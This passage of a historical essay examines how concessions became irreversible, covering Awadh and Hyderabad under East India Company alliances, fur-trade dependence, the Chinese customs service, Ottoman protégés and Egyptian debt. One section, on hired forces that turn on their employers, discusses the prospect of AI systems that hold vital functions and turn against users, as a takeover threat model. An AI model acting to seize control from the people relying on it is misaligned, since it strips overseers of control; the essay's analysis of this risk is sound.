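All three things happened to some degree in Awadh, a rich state on the Ganges plain that the British called Oudh. *Oudh and the East India Company, 1785-1801* (Basu 1943) describes an army with a formidable reputation until the Company defeated it at Buxar in 1764. The English commander-in-chief still feared that the ruler, the nawab Shuja-ud-daula, would try to avenge the defeat. In 1768 the Company therefore got him to sign a treaty in which he agreed to limit his army to 35,000 men and not to arm or drill 9,500 of them as the English did their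 sepoys (Indian infantry).

From 1773 the nawab could hire a Company brigade by the month. When he died in 1775, his son Asaf-ud-daula signed a new treaty in which the Company agreed to defend Awadh against all enemies. One brigade stayed permanently at Cawnpore, and a second, supposedly temporary, arrived at Fathgarh in 1777. By 1785 the two had 10,611 men. The nawab paid for them but had to apply to the Resident, the Company's agent at his court, to use them.

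His ministers then acted roughly as the steps above would predict. They disbanded some of the best units, and most of those men went to serve other rulers. They spread most of the remaining troops around the districts under the revenue collectors. Each collector could keep part of his district's rent to pay for a set number of soldiers. Nobody checked, so collectors hired fewer men and pocketed the difference.

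On paper, the collectors' troops still numbered 11,663 cavalry and 44,708 infantry in 1782–83, far more than the treaty of 1768 had allowed, so the treaty limit cannot have caused the army's decline. In 1796 the Resident, George Cherry, reported that the muskets were useless and that the men had taken up "the profession of bankers and zamindars [landholders] more than of soldiers". In 1798, battalions that should have had 500 men had no more than 300, many of them in their seventies and living at home.

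Disuse may not explain all of this. Basu blames the nawab's character as well as the Company's protection, and Asaf-ud-daula was a very inattentive ruler, who kept 3,000 fine saddle horses and never rode them. But a comparison within Awadh suggests that disuse mattered. Almas Ali Khan, one of the collectors, served the same nawab under the same treaty as the others, but his districts were the most exposed to raids by the Marathas and Sikhs. He still needed his soldiers, and they stayed in good order. He was also the ablest of the collectors, which may explain part of the difference.

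Protection also shielded rulers from the usual consequences of neglect. Basu thinks that without the Company's troops, either the Marathas or a strong collector would have ended Asaf-ud-daula's reign earlier.

### Awadh tries to take the work back

The nawab's government noticed that the arrangement was expensive and tried repeatedly to get rid of the second brigade. It asked for the brigade's removal in 1779 but gave way. In 1781 the two sides signed an agreement that included withdrawing the brigade, but the withdrawal was the only term they didn't carry out. In 1784 the governor-general, Warren Hastings, promised to recall the brigade, but he dropped the idea when his council in Calcutta objected.

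The ministers also planned to defend the country with a chain of forts along the north-western frontier, manned by their own troops and supported by a single Company brigade. Hastings approved. When a Sikh invasion seemed likely in 1785, the ministers ordered four of their best battalions and Almas's men to the frontier, probably to show that they could manage. Calcutta suggested sending the Fathgarh brigade instead, and the nawab, wanting to please, called Almas back.

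Hastings's successor, John Macpherson, then insisted that the nawab disband those four battalions. They had 3,000 men and nine guns and cost 25,000 rupees a month, while the Fathgarh brigade cost 145,000. If the two Company brigades were about the same size, each of their soldiers cost the nawab more than three times as much as one of his own. The extra money partly paid for better troops. But Macpherson's stated reason for rejecting the plan was that the Company couldn't risk leaving even part of Awadh's defence to the nawab. He also wanted Awadh to keep paying for an army that the Company could barely afford.

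The nawab could hardly retrain his army either. The obvious way was to hire European officers, but the treaty of 1775 let him employ only those the governor-general approved. Lord Cornwallis, who became governor-general in 1786, refused on principle to lend British officers to Indian rulers. He had some grounds, since one captain had charged the nawab for a full regiment while commanding a few orderlies.

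In 1787 Cornwallis refused to withdraw any troops because the nawab's own army was too weak to keep the peace. He then recommended that the nawab disband more of that army to save money. Each judgement is defensible alone, but the second would worsen the weakness that Cornwallis had given as his reason for keeping the troops.

### The treaty of 1801

Sa'adat Ali, who became nawab in 1798, began to repair the damage. He abolished the sale of commands and paid his soldiers on time, and the Resident, John Lumsden, thought the remaining reforms would take time. But in 1799, before he could finish them, the new governor-general, Richard Wellesley, told him to replace most of his army with more Company troops. The nawab answered that the treaty of 1798 provided for extra troops only in an emergency, and asked for help in reforming his own. Wellesley held that the Company alone could judge what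 was necessary. In January 1800, when the first new regiments were ready to enter Awadh, Wellesley's agent told the nawab that they didn't need his consent.

By November 1800 the Resident had disbanded 23 of the nawab's 33 infantry battalions. This saved about 1.7 million rupees a year, while the new Company cavalry and infantry cost over 3.1 million. The nawab, Sa'adat Ali, wrote that he would probably be unable to pay for them. Basu says he had paid with unprecedented regularity, but Wellesley treated the letter as grounds for demanding land.

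In the treaty of November 1801 the nawab gave up territory with a gross revenue of 13.5 million rupees a year in place of the subsidy. His whole revenue four years earlier had been 23.8 million, so he was handing over about 57 per cent of it. The Victorian Web lists the districts, which included Allahabad, Cawnpore, Gorakhpur and Bareilly. Basu's figures for the whole period look like this:

| Date | Company troops in Awadh | What the nawab gave for them | The nawab's own army |
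|---|---|---|---|
| 1785–97 | 10,611 in 1785 | 5 million rupees a year, 5.6 million from 1797 | Over 56,000 on paper in 1782–83 |
| 1798 | At least 10,000 | 7.6 million rupees a year | 33 infantry battalions and 10,859 horsemen when the disbanding began |
| 1801 | The earlier force and the regiments added in 1800 | Land yielding 13.5 million rupees a year | Five infantry battalions, 2,000 horsemen and up to 300 gunners, besides guards for tax collectors |

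The concession probably became harder to withdraw both because Awadh had lost forces of its own and because the Company had grown stronger. In 1768 the Company was afraid of Awadh's army. By 1800 the Resident could tell the nawab either to accept the new troops or to release the Company from its duty to defend him, and Basu thinks Wellesley was probably certain which the nawab would choose. But the nawab may not have been free to choose the second option. In September 1801 Wellesley's secretary wrote that the Company's right to secure its interests in Awadh "exists independently of his Excellency's will". A nawab with a good army would still have faced a Company determined to stay, but he could have bargained.

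The nawab of Awadh had lost the organisation that made soldiers into his army, with its officers, regular pay, inspections and working muskets. Awadh still had men who could fight. It remained one of the main recruiting grounds for the armies of northern India, and many of its men fought for the Company.

### Hyderabad

In 1795 the Nizam of Hyderabad, who ruled much of the Deccan plateau, asked the Company for help against the Marathas. The Company refused, because its promise to lend him troops did not allow him to use them against its allies, and the Marathas defeated him at Kurdla. He then turned to France and built up a corps of 14,000 sepoys under French officers, according to Panikkar's *The Evolution of British Policy Towards Indian States, 1774-1858* (1929).

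Wellesley wanted the Nizam's help in a war against Tipu Sultan of Mysore and the French out. Under the treaty of 1798, the Nizam agreed to dismiss the French-officered corps and take six battalions of Company troops, at a price Panikkar puts at about 2.6 million rupees a year. The alliance was permanent, and the Nizam could deal with other states only through the Company. The French corps disbanded without a fight.

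The Nizam lost the choice between two suppliers of troops rather than military skills, since he had been hiring his best troops before 1798 as well. Hawaii gave up much the same choice when its king promised not to lease a port to anyone but the United States.

A second treaty followed in October 1800. Telangana360's *Hyderabad Treaty of Subsidiary Alliance* (2026) lists the enlarged force as eight infantry battalions and two cavalry regiments, with artillery. A manuscript essay, *The Marquess Wellesley K.G. in India, 1798-1805*, puts it at 10,000 men. In return, the Nizam gave up the land he had gained from the defeat of Mysore, rated at 6.2 million rupees a year, to settle a payment of 4 million. Wellesley recommended the deal as the model for Awadh.

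The Nizam's officers were still not completely obedient. After the battle of Assaye in 1803, they refused to let British wounded into two of their forts. *A Collection of Treaties Engagements and Sanads Relating to India* (1929) records the response, an extra treaty article of January 1804 that required each side to open its forts to the other's troops.

### The Contingent and Berar

The cession of 1800 covered the cost of the subsidiary force. The Nizam later lost the province of Berar over arrears for a separate force, the Hyderabad Contingent. This was officially his own army, but British officers commanded it, and he paid them far more than the Company paid its own officers. The commandant received £5,000 a year. Sikandar Jah, who ruled until 1829, borrowed at very high interest to pay for the troops, according to *Economic crisis of the Nizams* on the Indian government's Indian Culture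 website.

In 1853 the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, wrote that the Contingent had caused the Nizam's debt. That year the Nizam assigned districts yielding an estimated 5 million rupees a year to the Company to cover the Contingent's pay. A letter in The Spectator of 12 August 1876 quotes Dalhousie's complaint that the Resident had become by turns "an importunate creditor and a bailiff in execution". Two weeks later, a writer replying in The Spectator blamed the arrears on bad government in Hyderabad instead, and pointed out that the Nizam had already assigned land in the same way to pay Arab soldiers, whom the writer believed he kept as a counterweight to the British forces.

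Both explanations can be true. A better-run state would have fallen behind more slowly, but it would still have paid for an army it didn't command and a second one to balance it.

Indian Culture calls the transfer a permanent cession, but the first letter describes it as an assignment, which left the Nizam's title intact. In practice the difference was small. In 1860 the British gave back some of the districts but kept Berar, and the Nizam never recovered it. Under an agreement of 1902 the British paid a fixed 2.5 million rupees a year for it (Hansard (1903)). By then the Nizam was negotiating over the rent, and an official telegram in *Telegraphic Correspondence with the Secretary of State for India* (1902) shows Lord Curzon's government ready to grant his request that it be due in good and bad seasons alike.

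### Did Wellesley intend this?

Wellesley's government openly stated the purpose of the subsidiary alliances in a dispatch to the Resident at Hyderabad. The aim, as Panikkar quotes it, was to place the states "in such a degree of dependence on the British power" that they could do nothing to endanger it. Some accounts date the dispatch to 1801, but Panikkar's date of 4 February 1804 deserves more trust because his footnote gives the exact day and the addressee.

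If the 1804 date is right, Wellesley's government wrote the dispatch after the policy had largely succeeded, so it is weaker evidence of what he planned in 1798. There is earlier evidence for Awadh. In November 1799, when Sa'adat Ali offered to abdicate, Wellesley objected to letting a son succeed him because it would get in the way of Wellesley's "grand object" of exclusive civil and military authority over the country.

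Most of the decay of Awadh's army happened before Wellesley arrived, under men who had no plan to make the state dependent. Hastings and the Company's directors in London both wanted to withdraw the second brigade. Wellesley exploited a dependence that already existed in Awadh, whereas in Hyderabad he set out to create it.

### Hired forces that turn on their employers

Warnings about AI have focused more on takeovers than on atrophy. James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026), an essay written with extensive AI assistance, collects historical parallels for thirteen dangers of artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), including a group about mercenaries. Miller argues that people may give powerful systems control of vital functions, treating them as loyal contractors without ever binding the systems' interests to their own. An employer whose hired troops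 already hold the forts and the treasury is then worse off than if he had never hired them.

His examples include the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperors' household troops, who murdered the emperor Pertinax in 193 and auctioned the throne. He also cites the Saxons, whom British rulers hired to fight raiders after the Roman army left, and who ended up founding their own kingdoms. The most interesting example for AI is probably the Janissaries, soldiers whom the Ottoman sultans took from their families as boys and raised to be loyal only to the court. This worked for generations, but the corps then became an interest group and killed a reforming sultan, which is a worrying precedent for designers who hope to train loyalty into an AI system.

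Still, we can't infer from Miller's list how often this happens, because it contains only forces that turned. Swiss guards have served the popes for five centuries without seizing the Vatican. Some cases also fit badly. Miller counts Microsoft as a mercenary that IBM hired to supply an operating system, but Microsoft didn't break its contract. It kept the right to sell the system to IBM's competitors, so the problem was a badly drafted agreement. And the account of the Saxons goes back largely to Gildas, a sixth-century churchman writing a sermon on the sins of British rulers.

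The essay's bigger omission is whether the employer still had other trained soldiers. Within months of the Praetorian Guard selling the throne, Septimius Severus marched on Rome with the legions of the Danube frontier, dismissed the whole Guard and replaced it with his own men. Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the Janissaries in 1826, once he had artillery troops who would obey him. Both rulers could do this because they had other trained soldiers, which the British rulers who hired the Saxons apparently lacked.

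Atrophy of the ceding side's own forces or skills makes a takeover much more dangerous, and it can do harm even without one. For most of the period in which Awadh lost its army, the East India Company's troops there did what the treaties said. If the parallel holds for AI, people need to find out separately whether a system would act against its users and whether those users could do without it.

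### Guns, kettles and older crafts

According to an old claim, Native American peoples lost their craft and weapons skills by trading furs and skins for guns and metal goods. If this is true, whole societies lost skills through trade, without any treaty or garrison.

George Hunt made a strong claim about dependence in *The Wars of the Iroquois* (1940), arguing that the Iroquois came to rely on European goods so quickly that they went to war for the furs to pay for them. Arthur Ray's *Indians in the Fur Trade* (1974) describes a growing reliance on traders among the Cree and Assiniboine of western Canada. Hudson's Bay Company traders reported that some hunters could no longer use a bow and went hungry when gunpowder ran short.

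Other historians doubt much of this. Daniel Francis and Toby Morantz, in *Partners in Furs* (1983), found that the Cree east of James Bay still lived largely by their own hunting and traded on terms they could influence. Brian Given, in *A Most Pernicious Thing* (1994), concluded that early muskets were often worse weapons than bows, so hunters and warriors had little reason to give up the bow. The traders' reports are also questionable evidence, because a trader who wanted more stock had reason to write that his customers would starve without it.

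The evidence of lost skills differs by craft. Potters in much of the Northeast gave up making clay vessels as brass kettles spread, and few people kept making stone blades where they could get steel. The bow lasted much longer, especially on the plains, where a rider could shoot several arrows at a bison in the time it took to reload a musket. People also learned new crafts, such as cutting arrowheads out of worn-out kettles.

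Patrick Malone's *The Skulking Way of War* (1991) shows why skill loss may be the wrong explanation for dependence on guns. The Native peoples of southern New England became better marksmen than most colonists, cast their own bullets and repaired their own guns. But they had never known how to make gunpowder, which only Europeans could provide, and a shortage of it hurt them badly in their war against the colonists in 1675–76.

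Once a neighbouring people had guns, it was dangerous for even perfectly skilled archers to give up their own. The rivals' adoption of guns had increased the danger of going back, and practice with the bow could only partly reduce it.

David Silverman's *Thundersticks* (2016) argues that many Native peoples came to need guns and powder, but that this did not make them subordinate to any one colonial power. For long periods they could buy from the Dutch, English, French or Spanish, and a supplier who demanded too much lost their trade and perhaps their alliance. The Choctaws of the lower Mississippi lost that choice, according to Richard White's *The Roots of Dependency* (1983). They played the French off against the British until France gave up its territory there in 1763. British traders then brought in large amounts of rum and credit, the Choctaws overhunted deer to pay for it, and they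 eventually lost land because of their debts.

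## Local groups that came to profit from the arrangement

Local beneficiaries are people on the ceding side whose income or standing depends on the concession. In Awadh, revenue collectors made money by hiring too few soldiers, so a nawab who wanted a working army again would have had to take that money away from them. The Hawaiian planters who pressed their king to give up a harbour were also local beneficiaries, and firms that build their business on an AI service may turn out to be local beneficiaries too.

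Local groups that profit from a concession complicate the exit test. A country may lose little by withdrawing, or even end up better off, and still be unable to withdraw because the few people who would lose can stop the government from trying.

### Why a few can outweigh many

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why such small groups often win. Suppose a concession earns ten merchants 1,000 a year each and costs 100,000 taxpayers 0.2 a year each. The merchants gain 10,000 and the taxpayers lose 20,000, so the country would be better off without it. If a campaign to sway the government costs 500, any one merchant would pay the whole sum to protect his 1,000. The taxpayers could fund their own campaign with only 0.005 each, but no single contribution decides the outcome, and a taxpayer who gives nothing still saves the 0.2 if the others succeed.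 So each has a reason to leave it to the rest.

Large groups can overcome the free-rider problem by offering members something that outsiders don't receive, or by compulsion, as with union dues. People also join boycotts and revolutions that, by Olson's reasoning, they should leave to others. A government that can tax 100,000 people doesn't need to persuade them to fund a campaign, so it could withdraw the concession on their behalf. Whether it wants to depends partly on what it gains from the concession.

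### Robinson's theory of collaboration

The British historian Ronald Robinson argued in *Non-European foundations of European imperialism* (1972) that European control overseas rested on local intermediaries. He began by asking how so few Europeans could govern so many people. Around 1900, roughly a thousand members of the Indian Civil Service governed well over 200 million people. They could not have collected taxes, judged disputes and kept order alone, and governments in Europe were unwilling to pay for many more officials. The officials needed chiefs, ministers, landholders, merchants and clerks who already had authority or local knowledge, and these people had their own aims.

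An intermediary had to keep bargains with both the Europeans and his own people. He supplied the Europeans with taxes, labour, trade or peace in return for money, office or support against his rivals. But he was useful to them only while his own people obeyed him, so he could not give away too much. Europeans who pressed him too hard destroyed the authority they relied on. Robinson concluded that the available intermediaries largely determined what form European control took, and that this control ended when the Europeans ran out of them.

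On this theory, a society could in principle end foreign control by refusing to cooperate. But a chief who refuses alone loses his position, and the Europeans offer it to a relative. Intermediaries may therefore each keep serving the foreigners even if all of them want the foreigners gone.

*Cooperation and Empire* (Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues) treats the theory as worth reviving but raises several objections. The theory divides people too neatly into colonisers and colonised and concentrates on elites and high politics. The word "collaboration" also suggests treason, especially to readers who associate it with the Nazi occupation of Europe. The book prefers "cooperation", though it acknowledges that this word can make exploitation sound friendly.

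Their objection about coercion matters most for reversibility. When cooperation failed, colonial states usually tried to enforce it with violence, and some of the local rulers who consented to European rule in writing had little choice. Someone who serves under threat would be glad to see the concession end, so he isn't a beneficiary, even if he is useful to the holder. The theory can also become true by definition if we count everyone who did not rebel as a collaborator. To use it, we need separate evidence that the intermediaries gained.

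Some intermediaries profited from the arrangement while knowing that it harmed others. Ghulam Husain Khan, whose family had served the Mughal and Bengal governments, offered his services to the British in the 1770s. He also described how the Company's misgovernment was draining Bengal's wealth and harming its nobility and ordinary people. Bührer and colleagues reserve the term "collaboration" for cases like his.

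### The Chinese customs service

China's foreign-run customs service began as a temporary measure in 1854, after rebels called the Small Swords took the Chinese city of Shanghai and drove out the customs collectors. Foreign diplomats feared that if nobody collected the duties, the treaties that had opened the port to trade might break down, so foreign inspectors began to assess the duties. The arrangement worked well, and local officials of China's ruling Qing dynasty let it continue after the rebellion collapsed, according to Richard Horowitz in *The Chinese Maritime Customs Service, 1854–1949*.

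In 1861 the Qing created a foreign office, the Zongli Yamen, which took over the foreign customs inspectorate and soon extended it to every treaty port. Its ministers had doubts at first but quickly saw the value of using foreign inspectors. The inspectors worked out what each ship owed, and the merchants paid Chinese customs banks. Since the inspectors never handled the money, they had fewer chances to steal it. They also reported their assessments directly to Beijing, which gave the central government a firmer hold on this revenue than on its other taxes.

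The Qing government could still discipline the service. Its first head, Horatio Nelson Lay, bought a flotilla of gunboats for the Qing in 1862, but its British commander had agreed in writing to take orders only from Lay. Lay also demanded more power and threatened to take over collecting the duties. The Qing dismissed him and sent the ships back. His successor, Robert Hart, told his staff in 1864 that they belonged to "a Chinese, and not a foreign Service".

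Besides assessing taxes, Hart's service paid for much of the Qing effort to modernise the army and industry, supplied officials who knew foreign languages, and helped settle diplomatic crises. The Qing also used its revenue as security for foreign loans. At first these were small, and the Qing used them carefully, for example to pay for reconquering Xinjiang from Muslim rebels. After China lost a war to Japan in 1895 and the Boxer War in 1900, the Qing had to borrow heavily against the customs to pay the indemnities the victors demanded. The lenders' governments then took a much closer interest in who ran the service, and the British minister in Beijing obtained a promise that its next head would be British.

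During the revolution of 1911, many ports were in provinces that had declared independence, and the lenders feared for the security of their loans. Hart's successor, Francis Aglen, agreed with foreign representatives that the service would collect the duties itself and hold the money to repay foreign debts. The desperate government in Beijing supported the agreement. Aglen later called the service an *imperium in imperio*, a state within a state, which ultimately rested on the foreign powers. The service still formally belonged to the Chinese government, but the terms on which China could use its own customs revenue had changed completely since 1861.

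### When the government is itself the beneficiary

In *Hans van de Ven on the Chinese Maritime Customs Service*, the historian says the customs supplied 30 to 50 per cent of the central government's revenue. If Beijing had abolished the foreign inspectorate, Chinese collectors would have brought in some of that money. But if the customs supplied 40 per cent of revenue and the new collectors passed on only half of what was due, the government would have lost a fifth of its income. In 1854, when the service covered one port, abolishing the inspectorate would have cost the government hardly anything.

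The Qing government, which had the authority to end the concession, was probably also its largest Chinese beneficiary. The losers were more scattered. Local officials presumably lost chances to keep some of the duties for themselves, and Chinese candidates could not rise to the senior posts. Horowitz thinks that in the 1860s and 1870s Hart could plausibly argue that too few Chinese had the languages or education for these posts. By the 1910s this was no longer true, but Aglen still chose not to recruit or promote Chinese staff to positions of authority.

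After 1916, the government in Beijing could barely enforce its orders in the provinces, and rival warlords fought over the country. This weakened the customs service less than one might expect, because Aglen kept it financially useful to whoever held the capital. In the early 1920s Sun Yat-sen, who led the rival Nationalist Party from Canton, demanded a share of the service's revenue. The foreign powers refused, but wanting a share gave him a reason to want the service to keep collecting.

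The Beijing government dismissed Aglen in 1927, after he refused to collect a new surtax for it, but it kept the foreign inspectorate. Two years later the Nationalists, who by then controlled most of China, chose Frederick Maze, Hart's nephew, to head the service. They passed over the British Foreign Office's candidate and ignored Japanese pressure to appoint a Japanese one. Maze promoted more Chinese officials and brought in money that the Nationalists badly needed. Where a local strongman controlled a port, Maze sometimes agreed to give him the revenue left after the service had paid the foreign debts. Rival factions therefore had a reason to leave the customs houses alone.

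Van de Ven thinks the Chinese are mistaken to remember the service as foreign. He argues that it belonged to the Chinese state, was remarkably free of corruption and helped hold the country together at critical moments. This seems fair for most of Hart's time but is harder to accept after 1911, when, according to Horowitz, the service mainly collected debts for foreign financial interests.

The long life of the Chinese Maritime Customs Service is poor evidence that China could not have ended it. Chinese governments dismissed its head in 1863 and 1927, and in 1906 they moved it to a different ministry over the protests of foreign diplomats. Until 1895 they kept it mostly because they were satisfied with it. Large loans then made it dangerous to interfere with, but later governments also still wanted the revenue. Beijing would have given much the same answer in 1880 and 1920 if asked whether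 it was content with the arrangement, though leaving would have been far harder by 1920.

### Ottoman subjects under foreign protection

Some Ottoman subjects gained much more from the privileges their governments granted than the governments did. The sultan gave each foreign ambassador patents, called berats, for local staff such as interpreters (dragomans), who were usually Greeks, Armenians or Jews. A berat holder paid lower customs duties, could turn to a foreign consul for help and in some cases was exempt from Ottoman criminal courts. He could therefore undercut merchants without protection, as Sonyel explains in *The Protégé System in the Ottoman Empire and Its Abuses*. Ambassadors began to sell berats to wealthy merchants who did no work for them. The French traveller Volney put the price at 5,000 to 6,000 livres in 1785.

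Historians disagree widely about how many people had protection. Maurits van den Boogert (*The Capitulations and the Ottoman Legal System*, 2005; reviewed in Gautier 2008) gives the low figures, and Sonyel gives the higher ones.

| Date and place | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1793, Aleppo | About 1,500 | Men claiming to be consular interpreters, according to the governor |
| 1793, whole empire | 247 | Berat holders of nine European states, without Russia, in an Ottoman census |
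| 1806, the four missions with the most | About 40 each | Berats, according to a British embassy interpreter |
| 1860, Istanbul | About 50,000 | Ottoman subjects with foreign national status, as estimated by the American legation |

The figures for 1793 conflict less than they seem to. The governor was complaining about men who claimed to be exempt from tax, some of them with fictitious berats. A dragoman's protection also covered his children and two servants, and a governor who was losing taxes had reason to give a high count. The figure of 50,000 for 1860 probably reflects a change in how protection was granted. By then consuls were handing out passports and certificates of nationality, which the Porte did not issue and could not limit.

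In the eighteenth century the Porte still controlled the protection system fairly well. Its inspectors in Aleppo cancelled the privileges of all but six of the supposed interpreters, despite offers of bribes. Cassano (2024), reviewing van den Boogert's *The Capitulations and the Ottoman Legal System*, mentions Jirjis A'ida, an interpreter at the English consulate in Aleppo, whose case showed that the Porte could withdraw a berat (the document granting these privileges) over corruption. Van den Boogert rejects the idea that protection was a tool of European imperialism in this period, since the Porte issued the berats and repeatedly cut their number. The Porte also earned a small income by charging for them.

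The Porte tried a larger crackdown in January 1806. It told the embassies that berat holders must keep to the terms of their patents, and its officials said the sultan would rather face war with ten powers than back down. In June it ordered Greek shipowners to give up their Russian flags and papers within eight days or lose their property. The British ambassador, Charles Arbuthnot, had written home that, strictly speaking, the Porte had justice on its side, but he sent his interpreter to warn it that war with Russia would also mean war with Britain. The Porte gave way and settled for a promise that a Greek would have to live in Russia for three years before claiming Russian nationality.

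Berat holders and shipowners could not have forced the Porte to retreat by themselves. Foreign governments, each with its own reason to keep friends inside the empire, backed them. These governments held the concessions and paid for the campaign, whereas Olson's merchants pay for their own.

Protection then spread quickly, especially after the Crimean War. Edmund Hornby, a British judge in Istanbul, wrote that Britain, which then ruled the Ionian Islands, had given Ionian passports to many thousands more people than lived there. In 1858 the Ottoman governor of Samsun, on the Black Sea, gave a Greek peasant who claimed to be Russian a week to settle his affairs and leave for Russia. The man instead went along the coast to Trabzon and complained to the Russian consul that the governor had expelled him by force.

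An unprotected merchant could oppose this system or buy his way into it, and buying in was much easier. Suppose a town owes a tax of 1,000 and has 100 merchants, who pay 10 each. If 20 of them obtain protection and stop paying, the others pay 12.5. If 50 do, the others pay 20, and even a loyal subject has a reason to seek a passport. Each merchant who obtains protection leaves one fewer opponent and raises the tax on the rest, which gives them more reason to follow. The Ottoman case probably worked somewhat like this, although Sonyel's evidence shows only that merchants sought passports to avoid tax, not how much the remaining taxpayers had to make up.

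Some of the officials who should have stopped the arrangement also profited from it. In 1860 the British foreign secretary, Lord Russell, complained that Ottoman ministers enriched themselves in office by courting particular foreign powers and relied on foreign support against the resistance this caused. Russell was not neutral, since Britain was competing for the same influence, and most of Sonyel's witnesses are British consuls with an interest in blaming Russia. Sonyel also tends to treat the Christians who sought protection as disloyal. But lower taxes and a court that would treat him as an equal were reason enough for a Greek trader to apply for protection, without any foreign conspiracy.

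### How the British residents defended their privileges

In 1922 Turkish Nationalists defeated the Greek army and prepared to negotiate a peace that would end the capitulations. The British community in Constantinople printed a memorandum defending the capitulations, *The Capitulations* (1922), which survives in the Qatar Digital Library. Its members were foreigners, so they were not local beneficiaries in the strict sense, but some of their families had lived in Turkey for generations, and they openly made the arguments that local beneficiaries tend to make.

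They appealed first to law and history. Turkey had accepted in 1871 that no state could leave a treaty without the others' consent, and they wrote that nearly three and a half centuries had proved an Englishman could not live there without these rights. As evidence, they noted that British merchants had almost vanished from the interior. By 1914 one British business house was left in Aleppo and none in Damascus. This is an odd argument for the capitulations, because they had been in force throughout the decline.

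Then they listed what Britain would lose. British capital owned half of the quays and docks and nearly all of the telephone company, and before the war 46 per cent of the shipping through the Bosphorus was British. They stressed that about fifty British insurance companies with £350 million in capital and reserves did business in Turkey, although by their own estimate this might bring in only £750,000 a year. They also tried to present their private interest as a public one by warning that workmen and manufacturers in England would suffer.

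The residents' third argument was that Turks could not do the work. When the Nationalists wanted 75 per cent of the staff at a British-owned bank in Smyrna to be Turkish, the residents replied that few Turks had the qualifications. They doubted that Turks made up even 1 per cent of the clerks at European and American firms. But those firms had chosen whom to hire and train, so the residents were defending the arrangement by citing a shortage it had helped to create.

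The merchants were willing to give up some privileges. They admitted that they enjoyed "a favoured position" over taxes and accepted that foreigners might pay the same as Turks, provided foreigners kept their own courts. In a joint memorandum, included as an annex, the British, French and Italian chambers of commerce wrote that if Turkish pride required it, the Allies could declare the capitulations abolished and set up the same rights in another form. They wanted any real concessions made one at a time, starting with the least important, with each depending on how fairly Turkey had applied the last. A note on insurance law warned that any concession "inevitably leads to further mischievous demands". The merchants feared the slice-by-slice losses of Fearon's model, though for centuries the Ottomans had been the ones making concessions.

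Although the residents were a small group with a great deal to lose, the kind Olson expects to win, they lost because no government would fight for them. The French chamber of commerce complained that France and Italy had openly said they would never go to war with the Turks.

### Changing sides

Beneficiaries support a concession for what it gives them, so they may drop it when the holder grows weak or someone else makes a better offer. The French chamber of commerce is a small example. It had written a memorandum that called Turkish judges ignorant and corrupt. When the Nationalists got hold of it, they pressed the French authorities to have it withdrawn. The chamber disowned the memorandum, and its chairman resigned after 35 years' service. The merchants believed they would soon have to live under the government they had insulted.

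The change can be slow because nobody wants to go first. When Gandhi asked Indians in 1920 to stop cooperating with British rule, many boycotted schools and courts, but few officials resigned. A clerk who left alone would lose his salary and be replaced. In February 1946 sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied together in Bombay and other ports. By then the British expected to leave soon, so the sailors had much less to gain by staying loyal. The mutiny was only one reason the British left in August 1947, alongside the cost of the war and the strength of the nationalist parties, but it fits Robinson's claim that control fails as its intermediaries withdraw.

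People can also change sides without the institution disappearing. In the Chinese customs service, Maze worked for the Nationalists against the wishes of British diplomats, who had pressed him to stand aside. He was less loyal to the Nationalists after Japan invaded in 1937, when he kept the service running in occupied Shanghai and ignored orders to move to the wartime capital, partly to keep paying the foreign bondholders. The Japanese-backed government dismissed him after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

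The last foreign head, the American L. K. Little, had a Chinese deputy, Ding Guitang, the first Chinese to reach the service's leadership. In 1949, as the Communists were winning the civil war, Ding contacted them, and Zhou Enlai, one of their leaders, encouraged him to believe that the customs staff could keep their posts. Little went to Taiwan with the Nationalists and resigned in 1950, and Chinese officers succeeded him there. The abstract of van de Ven's *Breaking with the Past* dates the service's final collapse to 1952. By then China had Chinese officials who could run the customs, and Ding stayed on for a time under the new government.

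## Debt and foreign control of revenue

The Chinese customs service became much harder to dismiss once the Qing had pledged its revenue to foreign lenders. Debt can make other concessions harder to end too, because it uses up the money a government would need to buy one back or resist its holder. Sometimes trying to end a concession creates the debt. Egypt had to pay the Suez company 84 million francs after the award of 1864, and Persia took its first foreign loan to compensate the holder of a tobacco monopoly it had cancelled.

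### From borrowing to foreign control

A government that borrows abroad often offers a particular revenue as security, such as its customs duties or the taxes of a province. If it stops paying, the creditors may demand to collect that revenue themselves. When foreign creditors manage part of a state's revenue, the arrangement is called foreign financial control.

Suppose a government collects 100 a year, needs 70 to run the country and could buy back a concession for 120. Without debt, it could save enough to buy it back in four years. If it has borrowed 300 at 8 per cent, it pays 24 a year in interest and can save only 6, so buying it back would take twenty years. Then a bad harvest cuts revenue to 90. The government is now 4 short and has to borrow to pay its interest. When lenders stop lending, it defaults.

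If the creditors then take half the revenue, the government has 45 left for work that costs 70. It can't buy anything back, it will probably cut its army, and it can't easily raise a new loan because the creditors already hold the security.

Borrowing doesn't have to end like this. If the 300 had built railways that brought in another 24 a year, the government would have been no worse off. Creditors also need a way to take over a country's revenue against its will.

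### Egypt's borrowing

Ismail became ruler of Egypt in 1863 and wanted to make it a modern state, almost independent of the Ottoman sultan. Country Studies' *Khedive Ismail, 1863-79*, part of a Library of Congress history, lists 112 canals, 400 bridges, 480 kilometres of railway and 8,000 kilometres of telegraph line from his reign. Egypt's revenue grew a great deal, but it depended on the world price of cotton, and spending grew faster.

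Bay (2024), in *Mısır'da İflas ve Finansal Kontrol*, puts Egypt's debt at £3.3 million when Ismail took over and £95.8 million in 1875. When Ismail borrowed £11.9 million in 1868, he promised not to borrow again for five years, and in 1869 the Ottoman government restricted his right to borrow. He borrowed again in 1870 and 1872 anyway. In 1872, after he handed out large bribes in Istanbul, the sultan also allowed him to borrow without asking permission. The next year he borrowed £32 million at 7 per cent to deal with about £28 million of short-term debt.

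By 1875 Egypt's revenue was £9.2 million a year. Running the government and making payments on three long-term loans took £7.7 million. That left Ismail £1.4 million for everything else, including payments on short-term loans from French bankers at very high interest. In October the Ottoman government defaulted on its own debt, and lenders also became warier of Egypt.

The only asset Khedive Ismail could sell quickly was his stake in the Suez Canal Company. In November 1875 the British government bought his 176,602 shares, about 45 per cent of the capital, for £4 million. The money was about 4 per cent of what Egypt owed and covered only the year's most urgent payments. In 1880 the Egyptian government also sold its right to 15 per cent of the canal's profits.

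The text of the canal concession had not changed, but Egypt no longer earned anything from the canal as an owner. To buy the company out, it would have to pay for shares it had once owned.

### The debt commission

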